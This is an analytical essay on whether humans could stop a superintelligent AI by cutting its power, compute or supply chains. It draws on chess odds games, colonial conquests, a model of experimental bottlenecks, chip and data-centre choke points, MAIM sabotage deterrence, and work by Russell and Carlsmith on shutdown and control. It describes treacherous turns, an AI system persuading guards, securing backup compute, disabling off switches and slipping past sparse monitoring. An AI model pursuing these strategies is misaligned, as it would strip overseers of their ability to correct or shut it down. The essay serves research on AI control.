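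The number of rating points a knight is worth depends on the players' skill. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, says it is worth about 1,000 points to an international master, about 600 between himself and a student rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds, who lose pieces by accident all the time. Resources help more when their owner knows how to use them, so a town that owns the main switch but has never tried it benefits less from it, much as the eight-year-olds benefit less from an extra knight.

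Time matters about as much as material. Against grandmasters in the world's top 50, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, the rook-odds program had a performance rating of 2,909. In Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes and the program still moved at blitz speed, its performance rating was 2,321. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the difference in quality of play at about 600 points.

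A defender who only needs to avoid losing does even better. In the discussion of Kaufman's post, Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian player rated 2,082 on Lichess, posted three blitz draws against the rook-odds program that had just beaten Nakamura. He locked the pawns together so that neither side could break through, then moved his king back and forth, in one game until move 125. Benjamin won his first two games from similarly blocked positions, which have long been a weakness of chess programs. Restrepo chose which games to post, and Leela allows draws by repetition rather readily when it is behind. Even so, these draws are the closest example in the chess record to folding the hose, because the stronger player had no way to use its greater skill.

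### What chess leaves out

Under the rules of the March 2026 challenge for the double-knight version, a win doesn't count if it happens because the program crashed or lost its connection. This is reasonable for a chess prize, but it excludes the only kind of win the hose argument is about. In Jerusalem, one human got a draw because the computer crashed, in a position he would probably have lost. Chess is unfair to the weaker side in this respect, because people facing a dangerous AI system could turn it off without outplaying it.

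Chess also limits how large the weaker side's advantage can be. A queen handicap gives the weaker player 30% more material than the opponent, whereas an AI system that people discover early might have one data centre against the rest of the world. titotal points out that such a system would still need people to supply its electricity and hardware, and that even a very intelligent system would find it hard to stop a missile already on its way to its servers.

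Most of the other things chess leaves out would help the stronger side. Chess players take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait. Outside chess, it could act without waiting. Players also can't invent new pieces during a game. Chess pieces never change sides, but people can take bribes, believe lies or disagree about whether they have an enemy. One comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* adds that a smart agent with few resources would avoid an open fight. It would hide, make allies and gather strength, so a scenario that starts with humanity lined up against it assumes that the hard part is already done.

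It is harder to say which side hidden information favors. Both chess players see the whole board, whereas in life a system could conceal its plans, which probably helps the better liar. But people can keep secrets too, and a system with no data about a submarine's position can't find it by calculation alone.

On balance, chess seems to overstate the weaker side's chances. The two exceptions, the off switch and the weaker side's much greater resources, help most early on, before the system has hidden anything or recruited anyone.

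### Conquest

Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire by recruiting the Aztecs' local enemies. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. When the capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later, the besieging army included tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses Cortés and two other conquerors in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, and Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515. Kokotajlo argues that these small forces took over large regions within a few years although they had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and often quarrelled among themselves. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not enormously so, which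 suggests that an AI system might not need an enormous lead to take over either.

The usual objection is that disease accounts for much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor who had succeeded Moctezuma. The Inca Empire had just fought a civil war over who would succeed a ruler who had probably died in an epidemic. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests may require a period of chaos and disruption. Afonso is his best answer, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries, and many of them had guns. But Afonso took ports and left the empires behind them alone, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

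The objection about local allies supports both sides. If Tlaxcalans did most of the fighting, then 500 Spaniards did not defeat an empire on their own. But the Spaniards did persuade a large army to join them, and people worry that an AI system could do the same. The conquerors' steel, horses and ocean-going ships were the product of whole societies over many centuries, and the men who used them were no more intelligent than the people they attacked. Conquest is therefore evidence about gaps in technology, experience and immunity. It bears on intelligence only if an AI system could use its intelligence to gain equivalent advantages.

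The evidence from conquest also has a selection effect, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, four of whom eventually reached Mexico.

In the Mexican campaign, each side tried to cut off the other's supplies. In June 1520 the Aztecs stopped feeding the Spaniards inside Tenochtitlan and removed the bridges from the causeways out of the city. This worked, and Cortés lost hundreds of men as he fled. But the Aztecs did not finish off the survivors, who rebuilt their army among their allies. In 1521 Cortés came back and cut the aqueduct that supplied the city's drinking water. Either side can use a choke point if it can reach it, and the large city had more supply routes that could be cut than the small army did.

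The colonisation of Australia was slower and depended less on any one leader's cunning. Britain landed about a thousand people at Sydney in 1788, when, by historians' estimates, from 300,000 to more than a million Aboriginal people lived on the continent. Smallpox broke out around Sydney in 1789. Aboriginal fighters raided farms and delayed settlement in some places for years, and colonial governments later recruited Aboriginal troopers to fight other Aboriginal groups. In 1790 the colony had been close to starving while it waited for supply ships. The colonists depended on a channel, as the hose argument requires, but the people they were displacing could not stop ships at sea.

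### Gorillas and gnats

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines much more intelligent than they are. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide to do with the forests where gorillas live.

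The gorilla example shows that a large enough gap can leave the weaker side with no say at all, even when the stronger side, like the loggers, isn't trying to harm it. But gorillas did not design humans, could not inspect them, and never had anything humans needed that they could withhold. They also don't know that logging companies depend on diesel. The gorillas therefore have no hose, and the dispute is over whether people would be in the same position with AI.

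In her AI Impacts essay on counterarguments, Katja Grace doubts that intelligence explains humans' power over other animals. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that millions of people built up and shared, and from living among people who can coordinate. On this view, humans beat gorillas as a society, and a single machine somewhat smarter than a person would be more like Alice. Grace also cites the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years even with John von Neumann on the staff.

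This weakens the gorilla comparison less than it seems to, as Grace partly concedes. An AI system can read much of what humanity has written down, and she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating with each other. But people may choose not to let AI systems own things, sign contracts or vote, as Bob can.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Grace argues more broadly that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually outweigh a lead in all of those. Elephants are much smarter than gnats but have not defeated them. Among people, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are somewhat smarter than average, but not radically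 so, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

The gnats are a weak example because they don't stop elephants from doing anything, and surviving alongside a stronger agent is easier than controlling it. They survive because they are numerous and nobody has a strong reason to remove them.

The evidence about people deserves more weight, but humans may be too alike for their differences to tell us anything about a much larger gap. Grace uses chess to argue that the human range is not narrow. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between random moves and amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, based on estimates she took from an online forum. Computers took about 40 years to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

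Her answer shows that people differ a great deal in chess skill, and in chess those differences decide nearly every game. Wide differences in ability can therefore coexist with small differences in power, if the contest for power isn't much like chess. One reason brilliant people don't have much more power than others is that each has one body and 24 hours in a day, and needs other people's cooperation for almost everything. A system that can run as thousands of copies escapes the first two limits and might escape the third. Another reason is that most clever people aren't trying to take over anything, so their modest influence is weak evidence about an agent that is.

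Grace also distinguishes two ideas that are easily confused. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have more later, which favours people as long as they are in control. The second is that the more intelligent party will gain control even if it starts with less. A critic of the hose argument needs the second idea to be true, but human careers provide little evidence for it.

For the hose analogy, the chess results are the best evidence about how large an advantage people would need once a contest is under way, and they suggest a larger one than titotal's games did. The conquests are evidence about whether the weaker side can reach the channel and keep it closed, which the Aztecs managed for a few days and the people around Sydney never could. The gorillas show what happens to a side that has no channel to close. People do have one, since they build the data centres and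 know where the cables run, but that knowledge is useful only while an AI system still depends on those cables.

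## Choke points and delays that intelligence cannot remove

Some steps take the same time however intelligent the agent is, such as waiting for glue to set or putting a new medicine through trials that last years. If a superintelligence needed steps like these before it could do serious harm, people would have time to notice what it was doing and cut off something it depends on. This is probably the best technical case for the hose argument, and Luuk's model quantifies it.

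Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, argues that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however brilliant he was, because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. A superintelligence might have built the necessary collider sooner, but it would still have had to build it. Luuk expects a superintelligence to start with roughly what people know at the time and to slow down wherever the next step needs an experiment.

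### How the model works

Suppose two chemists are searching the same long list of recipes for a stronger glue, and each glue takes a week to set before anyone can test it. Intelligence affects only which recipe a chemist tries next.

In Luuk's model, intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis on its list. Otherwise it picks one at random, and r is the share of the hypotheses that are productive, meaning that they would turn out to help. The chance of picking a productive one is therefore

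π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

The intelligence multiplier M, the more intelligent agent's advantage in speed, is the ratio of the two agents' chances:

M = π(β_high)/π(β_low)

Say the better chemist has a β of 0.9, the other a β of 0.1, and one recipe in ten works. The better chemist's chance of picking a working recipe is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91. The other's chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. M is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. The table gives the average wait for a working glue when the share of recipes that work is different.

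| Share of recipes that work (r) | Wait with β = 0.9 | Wait with β = 0.1 | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 week | 1 week | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 weeks | 5.3 weeks | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 weeks | 9.2 weeks | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 1.11 weeks | 10 weeks | 9 |

The better chemist's advantage grows as good recipes become rarer, but only because the other chemist gets slower. The better chemist always waits about a week, and nobody can find a working glue in less time than that. M can't exceed the ratio of the two values of β, which is 9 here. For people trying to stop an AI system, the week matters more than the ratio because it is the time they have to act.

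### What the simulations found

Luuk then simulated agents that make a series of discoveries. Each world has 100 hypotheses, and the value of each depends on which others the agent has already confirmed. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, as in the technology tree of a strategy game. Most worlds contain duds, which never help. A failed test takes as long as a successful one. A run ends when the agent has no useful hypotheses left that it can test, and Luuk measures how long the run took.

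Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence, from almost random choice to perfect choice, for a total of 3,000 runs. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 units in the physical ones. Two scenarios, one digital and one physical, also have gates, which stand for required permissions. Luuk put the gates on the ten hypotheses that most others depend on. A gate makes a test take 20 times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

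| Scenario | Known at the start | Duds per real hypothesis | Time with β = 0.1 | Time with β = 0.9 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with gates | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

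The "connecting the dots" and "disaster waiting to happen" scenarios differ only in the number of duds, or useless ideas. Adding duds quadruples the multiplier but barely changes the more intelligent agent's time. Luuk sees a dilemma for people who expect a superintelligence to gain overwhelming power within days. They need both a large advantage in intelligence and a short total time, but the advantage is large only when there are many duds to avoid. If telling good ideas from bad takes physical experiments, the total time is long for everyone. The dilemma doesn't arise in the plain digital scenario, because the advantage is large and the tests are quick.

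In the digital domain, adding gates cuts the multiplier from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is true in relative terms. The agent with a β of 0.9 takes 4.9 times as long as before, while the one with a β of 0.1 takes only 1.6 times as long. But gates add more time in absolute terms for the less intelligent agent, 56 units compared with 41 in the digital domain and 1,340 compared with 867 in the physical domain.

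A faster agent's relative advantage shrinks when both agents have to wait equally long, because the wait adds proportionally more to the faster agent's total time. If a motorcyclist crosses town in 10 minutes and someone on foot takes 90, the ratio is 9. If both also have to wait 40 minutes at a railway crossing, the trips take 50 and 130 minutes, so the motorcyclist still arrives first but the ratio drops to 2.6. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

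A defender therefore shouldn't take much comfort from the lower multiplier. The useful result is the 41 extra units of time, about as long as two gates take. That is less than a minute if a unit is one second, and almost two days if it is an hour. The gates' designers can choose how long they take, but the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to look at what the system is doing.

### How much the model assumes

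Part of the result follows from defining β as a probability. It can't exceed 1, so no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, the value Luuk chose. Against an agent with a β of 0.009, the superintelligent agent's limit rises from 9 to 100, and it was 54.5 times as fast in the plain digital scenario. Nobody has measured people's β for tasks such as looking for weaknesses in software, so the limit of 9 is an illustration, not an estimate of a superintelligence's advantage over us.

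The same applies to the model's evidence that intelligence saturates. The formula alone limits the speed advantage of perfect agents over agents with a β of 0.9 to about 11%, since 1/0.9 is 1.11. Luuk takes the model's result, an advantage of 2% to 12%, as confirmation that there is little left to gain.

The minimum of one test per discovery is harder to dismiss, though it depends on agents testing one hypothesis at a time. Suppose a glue needs ten improvements and each test takes a week. Testing them one after another takes at least ten weeks. A chemist who understood glue well enough to predict all ten could mix the final recipe at once and wait a single week. Luuk's agents can't do this. He argues that better planning or more informative experiments would save only a constant factor, and that new ways of testing need tests of their own. But a factor of ten would matter a lot to people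 counting on ten weeks. His simulation also leaves out better instruments, which he accepts could make later tests much faster.

Running many tests at once can also save time. With a thousand pots, even a poor chemist could try a thousand recipes in a week. Luuk replies that this often can't shorten experiments in which each step depends on the last, and that running many experiments takes money, equipment and permission. An AI system would have to get these, and people could still refuse to provide them.

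The simulation also assumes that the gates hold. No agent can forge a permission, steal a password or find an unguarded route, so the simulation measures how much gates help if they work but doesn't test whether they would work against a superintelligence. Luuk discusses the possibility that every complex system has a flaw leading to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would always find it. In that case, he says, restricting control is futile and only giving the superintelligence acceptable goals would help. He answers that the superintelligence would have to find the flaw, have the access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. All three depend on how people built the particular system. This seems right, but then the safety comes from good engineering, and we can't use the formula to check whether the engineering is good.

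Luuk concedes two more weaknesses. First, in purely digital domains, such as automating money transfers or managing cloud servers with stolen credentials, a system may be able to experiment and act before anyone can respond. He recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring somebody to turn a physical key. Second, a system might persuade people to let it through. He wants important actions to need independent approval from several people, so that fooling one isn't enough. He also expects companies to resist these checks, because waiting for approval costs them money.

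The delays protect people most when an AI system would have to invent something in the physical world before it could do great harm, and least when the dangerous machine already exists. For example, if a password opens a dam's floodgates, a system that has the password can flood the valley without inventing anything.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

Luuk's gates are rules that people would have to set up, but the hardware behind AI already has some choke points because very few companies can make it. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of those chips, by the usual estimate. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

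In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to enriched uranium. Both are physical, hard to make and possible to track, whereas a person can carry an algorithm out of the country in their head. They propose that sellers get a licence for each sale of high-end chips and report who receives them. Chips could also estimate their location by measuring signal delays from known landmarks, and disable themselves if moved to a forbidden country.

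Blocking the supply of chips works slowly because the chips already in use keep running. Similarly, closing the factory that makes hoses limits how many people can spray water a few years from now, but it doesn't stop the man who is spraying now.

Data centres are closer to the hose itself. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that an AI data centre costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, mostly because of the chips. A gigawatt is roughly what 800,000 American homes use on average. The United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt complex, which would cost at least $250 billion at that rate. A site that size is hard to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the largest sites give off so much heat that companies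 can't easily put them underground.

Unlike chips, electricity has thousands of producers, so nobody could switch it off everywhere. But a single data centre gets its power through a few substations and transmission lines, with generators as a backup. It also needs cooling, and without it the chips have to shut down within minutes. Cutting off the power or the cooling works almost at once, but it has to be done at every site where the system is running.

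Hardware is a much better choke point before a leading AI system has finished training than afterwards. Training takes an enormous number of chips, usually in a few large buildings. A single copy of the finished system needs only a tiny fraction of those chips, so it could run in many more places.

Iran's war with the United States and Israel has shown how easily an attacker can close a data centre. In March 2026, drones directly hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. The strikes started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. More than six months later, one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, Hindustan Times reports. These were ordinary cloud-computing sites, and AI data centres are usually much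 larger and therefore easier to hit.

The drones closed the buildings for at least half a year, but Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions, so much of the work could continue elsewhere. Moving a large training run would be harder, because few other sites have enough chips.

### Could states sabotage each other's AI projects?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They claim that states can sabotage a rival's AI project with "relative ease", and that this already deters any state from trying to dominate the others with a superintelligence. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

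Their reasoning is that a state would feel threatened whether its rival controlled a superintelligence or lost control of one. It would therefore try to stop the project, using gentler methods first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of these:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers, or insiders whom the attacker has put under pressure, secretly spoil the training, for instance by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often.
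3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or their power plants.
5. The attacker strikes many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider it impractical to defend data centres. Nobody can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still ruin it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

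MAIM has one great advantage as a version of the hose argument. The saboteurs would act before a superintelligence exists, so their opponents would be other people. But for the same reason, their success would be little evidence about whether people could stop a superintelligence that was already running.

Most of the critics accept that states could damage a project but doubt that they could stop one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers can return to a saved copy of a model. If they save one every day and notice the sabotage after two weeks, they lose about two weeks. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other,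 but the MIRI analyst never saw this halt either side's progress. The games are weak evidence because the sample is small and the players' assumptions matter, but their results are consistent with what happened to Amazon's customers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, isn't confident in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that sabotage would delay a project even by months, or that a few months would be worth much. He expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors. Data centres are large and obvious today, but a state willing to accept some inefficiency could disperse or hide them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

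A threat also has to be credible. Mowshowitz argues that each state must be confident that a rival takes superintelligence seriously and would act, and that the action would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that sabotage might provoke a terrible response. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

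The saboteur also has to know when to strike. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warns that states will miss real threats and attack harmless projects. Counting chips and data centres isn't enough, because progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than American ones.

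Even good spies' alarms would often be false if real threats were rare. Suppose one suspicious project in 20 is a bid for superintelligence, and spies recognise 90% of these bids but also raise a false alarm about 10% of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, they would correctly identify 45 of the 50 real bids and wrongly accuse 95 of the 950 harmless projects. About two in three alarms would be false, and acting on a false alarm could start a war over a harmless project, such as a weather model.

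Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and judged that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, while MAIM depends on stopping a project in advance, so it doesn't matter whether a state could strike back after an attack or whether the victim can tell who sabotaged it. They also say that MAIM only needs to hold for some years, until states can agree on inspections. They suggest fully automated AI research as a line that no state should cross, and expect such research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence.

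This is a good answer to the comparison with nuclear weapons but a weaker one to Arnold, because a project could approach full automation through many small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. MIRI also considers automated research to be about the last point at which anyone could react, and notes that some people expect the final stage to go too fast for anyone to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to analysts at RAND, an American research institute, who object that a threatened state has little reason to stop, since it would lose the project whether it gave up or a rival wrecked it. The two outcomes aren't quite equal, because a state that carries on also loses whatever it spends before the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja add that preparing for sabotage takes money and time away from research. MAIM could therefore slow a determined state without stopping it. This claim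 is more modest than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it fits the evidence better.

MIRI proposes acting earlier, when companies make advanced chips or gather them in data centres. Rivals can see a chip factory more easily than they can judge how well a model does research. But the world would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI while the restriction lasted.

Two of the RAND analysts who raised that objection, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, favour nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry more resilient, so that states have less reason to panic or attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. This might well make war less likely,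 but outsiders can't easily stop an industry that can withstand an attack. The owner of a hardened data centre could still turn it off, but nobody else could if the owner refused or waited too long.

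## How a smarter agent can defeat an attempt to stop it

A data centre's owner could fail to turn off a dangerous AI system even if the system did nothing to interfere. Most people who write about loss of control expect the system to interfere as well. Their standard reply to the hose argument is that a smarter opponent acts before anyone tries to stop it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI system that people can still stop has good reason to cooperate, whatever it wants, because they would shut it down if it misbehaved. Once it is strong enough to prevent that, it no longer has this reason to cooperate and may turn against them, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". If he is right, years of good behaviour are weak evidence that a system is safe, since a harmless system and a patient dangerous one would act alike for as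 long as people could stop them.

The man with the hose has four ways to keep the water running, and each attacks a different premise of the hose argument.

| The man with the hose | An AI system | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Soaks his target before she has noticed the hose | Acts before anyone sees a reason to cut it off | Reach, because nobody gets to the channel in time |
| Fills a tank and carries it on his back | Secures a second source of power or computing | Dependence |
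| Talks her out of folding the hose | Persuades whoever holds the switch | Constant cost, because a cleverer talker makes the cut harder |
| Pulls the hose away when she reaches for it | Removes or disables the switch | No way round, because he prevents the cut |

These moves help each other. A system that nobody suspects has more time to secure a second source of computing power and electricity, and once it has one, it has less need to persuade anyone. Taking these resources tends to leave a bill or a gap in the records because they belong to somebody, while the only evidence of persuasion may be a guard who has sincerely changed his mind.

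Each move is also risky for the system, because a failed attempt gives people a reason to cut it off that they didn't have before. So we need to know why it would take that risk.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being turned off. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to fear death. The same reasoning applies to curing a disease or running a waterworks. The exceptions are odd goals, such as being switched off, and goals the machine will achieve before anyone can reach the switch. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as staying on or gaining money and power, are useful for very different goals.

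Carlsmith thinks people often conclude too quickly from this idea that an AI system will rebel. The system may have some reason to resist, but not enough. To rebel, it must also make plans and stick to them, consider plans that its designers would forbid, and care about results far enough ahead for the extra power to be useful. If it has ten minutes to finish a piece of code, it may not have time to take over more computers and use them. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce systems that meet most of these conditions, because companies want AI systems that can carry out long projects.

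Even then, the system will resist only if that is its best option overall. Carlsmith compares the system to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and living on the run, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job. Suppose she values a successful theft at 10 and getting caught at −30, compared with 0 for staying in her job. At 50%, the theft is worth −10 to her on average, so she doesn't steal. With the same values but a 90% chance of success, it is worth +6, so she does. She breaks even at 75%.

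A switch that would work often enough can therefore deter a system without anyone using it. Deterrence weakens as the capability gap grows. Carlsmith says that a system that could take over easily and in many different ways would run little risk of failing, and could probably find a way that didn't conflict with its scruples. Even a mild preference for being in charge might then be enough to make it try.

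### Russell's answer: a machine that is unsure of its goal

Russell proposes building machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. If someone reaches for the off switch, such a machine learns that it was probably about to do something she wouldn't like, so it has a reason to let her use it.

Russell worked out the mathematics with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine has a plan whose value to a person is U, which the machine doesn't know. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, the three choices are worth, on average:

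- carrying out the plan: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- letting her decide: E[max(U, 0)]

E[ ] is the average over everything the machine thinks possible. max(U, 0) appears because she allows good plans and stops bad ones. Letting her decide is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the AI system that runs a town's waterworks plans to flush the pipes tonight. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth +50 to the town and a 40% chance that it is worth −50, so going ahead is worth +10 on average. Asking the engineer first is worth 0.6 × 50, or +30, because she will stop the plan if it is bad. The system therefore does better by letting her control the switch.

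This result assumes that the engineer always makes the right decision. If she is wrong 20% of the time, asking her is worth +20, which is still better than going ahead. If she is wrong 40% of the time, asking her is worth the same as going ahead. When a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the machine should leave the decision to her only if she is wrong less often than its plans are. A machine that is 98% sure of its plan would therefore ignore an engineer who is wrong 5% of the time.

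That is a problem when the capability gap is growing, because the machine grows more confident while people stay as fallible as they were. If its confidence is justified, ignoring the engineer serves the town. The danger is a machine that is 98% sure and wrong, which could happen if its designers left out something people care about and it became certain of a mistaken goal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) gives examples in which programming errors remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

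The machine also has to remain uncertain about what people want. Once it believes it has learned everything about their preferences, it learns nothing new from an attempt to switch it off. The mathematics also depends on the machine already aiming to satisfy people's preferences, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

Researchers often call a machine corrigible if it doesn't resist being shut down or having its values changed. Carlsmith uses the word this way in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* and adds that a machine could be safe without being corrigible. It might want different things from us and object to being shut down, yet never try to kill anyone or take over.

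### Does it take a superintelligence to stop one?

Russell's proposal concerns what a machine wants. Carlsmith calls this motivation control and distinguishes it from option control, which is control over the options an agent has. In *How might we solve the alignment problem?*, he says that these options depend on the agent's capabilities and its environment, so people can intervene on either. Societies normally combine the two kinds of control, preventing theft both by locking doors and by teaching children that stealing is wrong.

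If option control worked perfectly, an AI would have no path to a takeover, whatever its motives. Many people consider such control hopeless against a superintelligence. Some imagine keeping the system in a sealed computer and expect it to find more ways out than anyone could block. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) quotes Bostrom's prediction that "sooner or later, it will out". Others imagine a superintelligence suddenly appearing in today's world, where nobody has prepared any defences against it.

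Carlsmith thinks the strongest route starts from the hypothesis that only a second superintelligent agent can keep the first from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If so, anyone who builds one needs at least one more to hold it in check. But the agents could cooperate to take over, and preventing this would probably be difficult. People could also lose control if the agents never cooperated and each pursued its own ends. Similarly, a town that hires a second armed gang to restrain the first is safe only while the gangs neither make a deal nor fight over the town.

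Carlsmith finds the hypothesis plausible but not clearly true. Somewhat less intelligent agents might be enough to restrain a superintelligence. So might AI systems that aren't agents, such as a program that only looks for security flaws, or ordinary tools whose workings people can check. Some contests may also heavily favour the defender, and people may have had years to strengthen their defences by the time anyone can build a superintelligence.

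Whether less intelligent agents can stop a smarter one depends partly on whether numbers can make up for ability. Carlsmith considers the argument that if enough agents with an IQ of 100 can do whatever one with an IQ of 101 can, and so on up the scale, then enough agents with an IQ of 100 can do whatever one with an IQ of 1,000 can. But he notes that by the same reasoning, enough mice could invent general relativity. One reader of *How might we solve the alignment problem?* replied that no number of four-year-olds can lift what a champion weightlifter lifts, because there isn't room for them all to hold the bar. This suggests that numbers can't make up for a large enough gap in ability, at least for tasks that are hard to divide, but it doesn't show how large that gap is.

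Carlsmith thinks option control can still be useful even if the hypothesis is true. As with the employee, closing some of the paths lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, which may be enough to make the attempt not worth the risk.

### Why it is hard to block every path

Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is that a superintelligence could use superhuman strategies, meaning plans that people couldn't have thought of beforehand or couldn't recognise while they were happening. People put safeguards where they expect trouble, so a plan nobody thought of gets past them, though people monitoring the agent may still notice it under way. Monitoring also fails if nobody can recognise the plan.

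Blocking every path in advance is hard even when the two agents are equally capable. Carlsmith describes two equally skilled robbers, one of whom must protect a painting from the other. The protector could think of any particular way to steal it, but there may be far too many for him to block, and the thief needs only one that is still open. This is a good reason to use guards as well as locks, because a guard has to recognise only the theft that the thief attempts.

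But the people guarding a system have limited time and attention. If the system needs five forbidden actions to escape and they check one action in a thousand, they have a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999^5) of checking at least one of the five. If it needs a thousand actions, the chance rises to 63%. Even then, the check comes too late if the system completes all thousand within a minute and the guards start work the next morning.

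Stopping the system may also be dangerous. If an army depends on an AI system during a war, its commanders might see signs of a takeover and still not dare to switch the system off, because the enemy would then invade.

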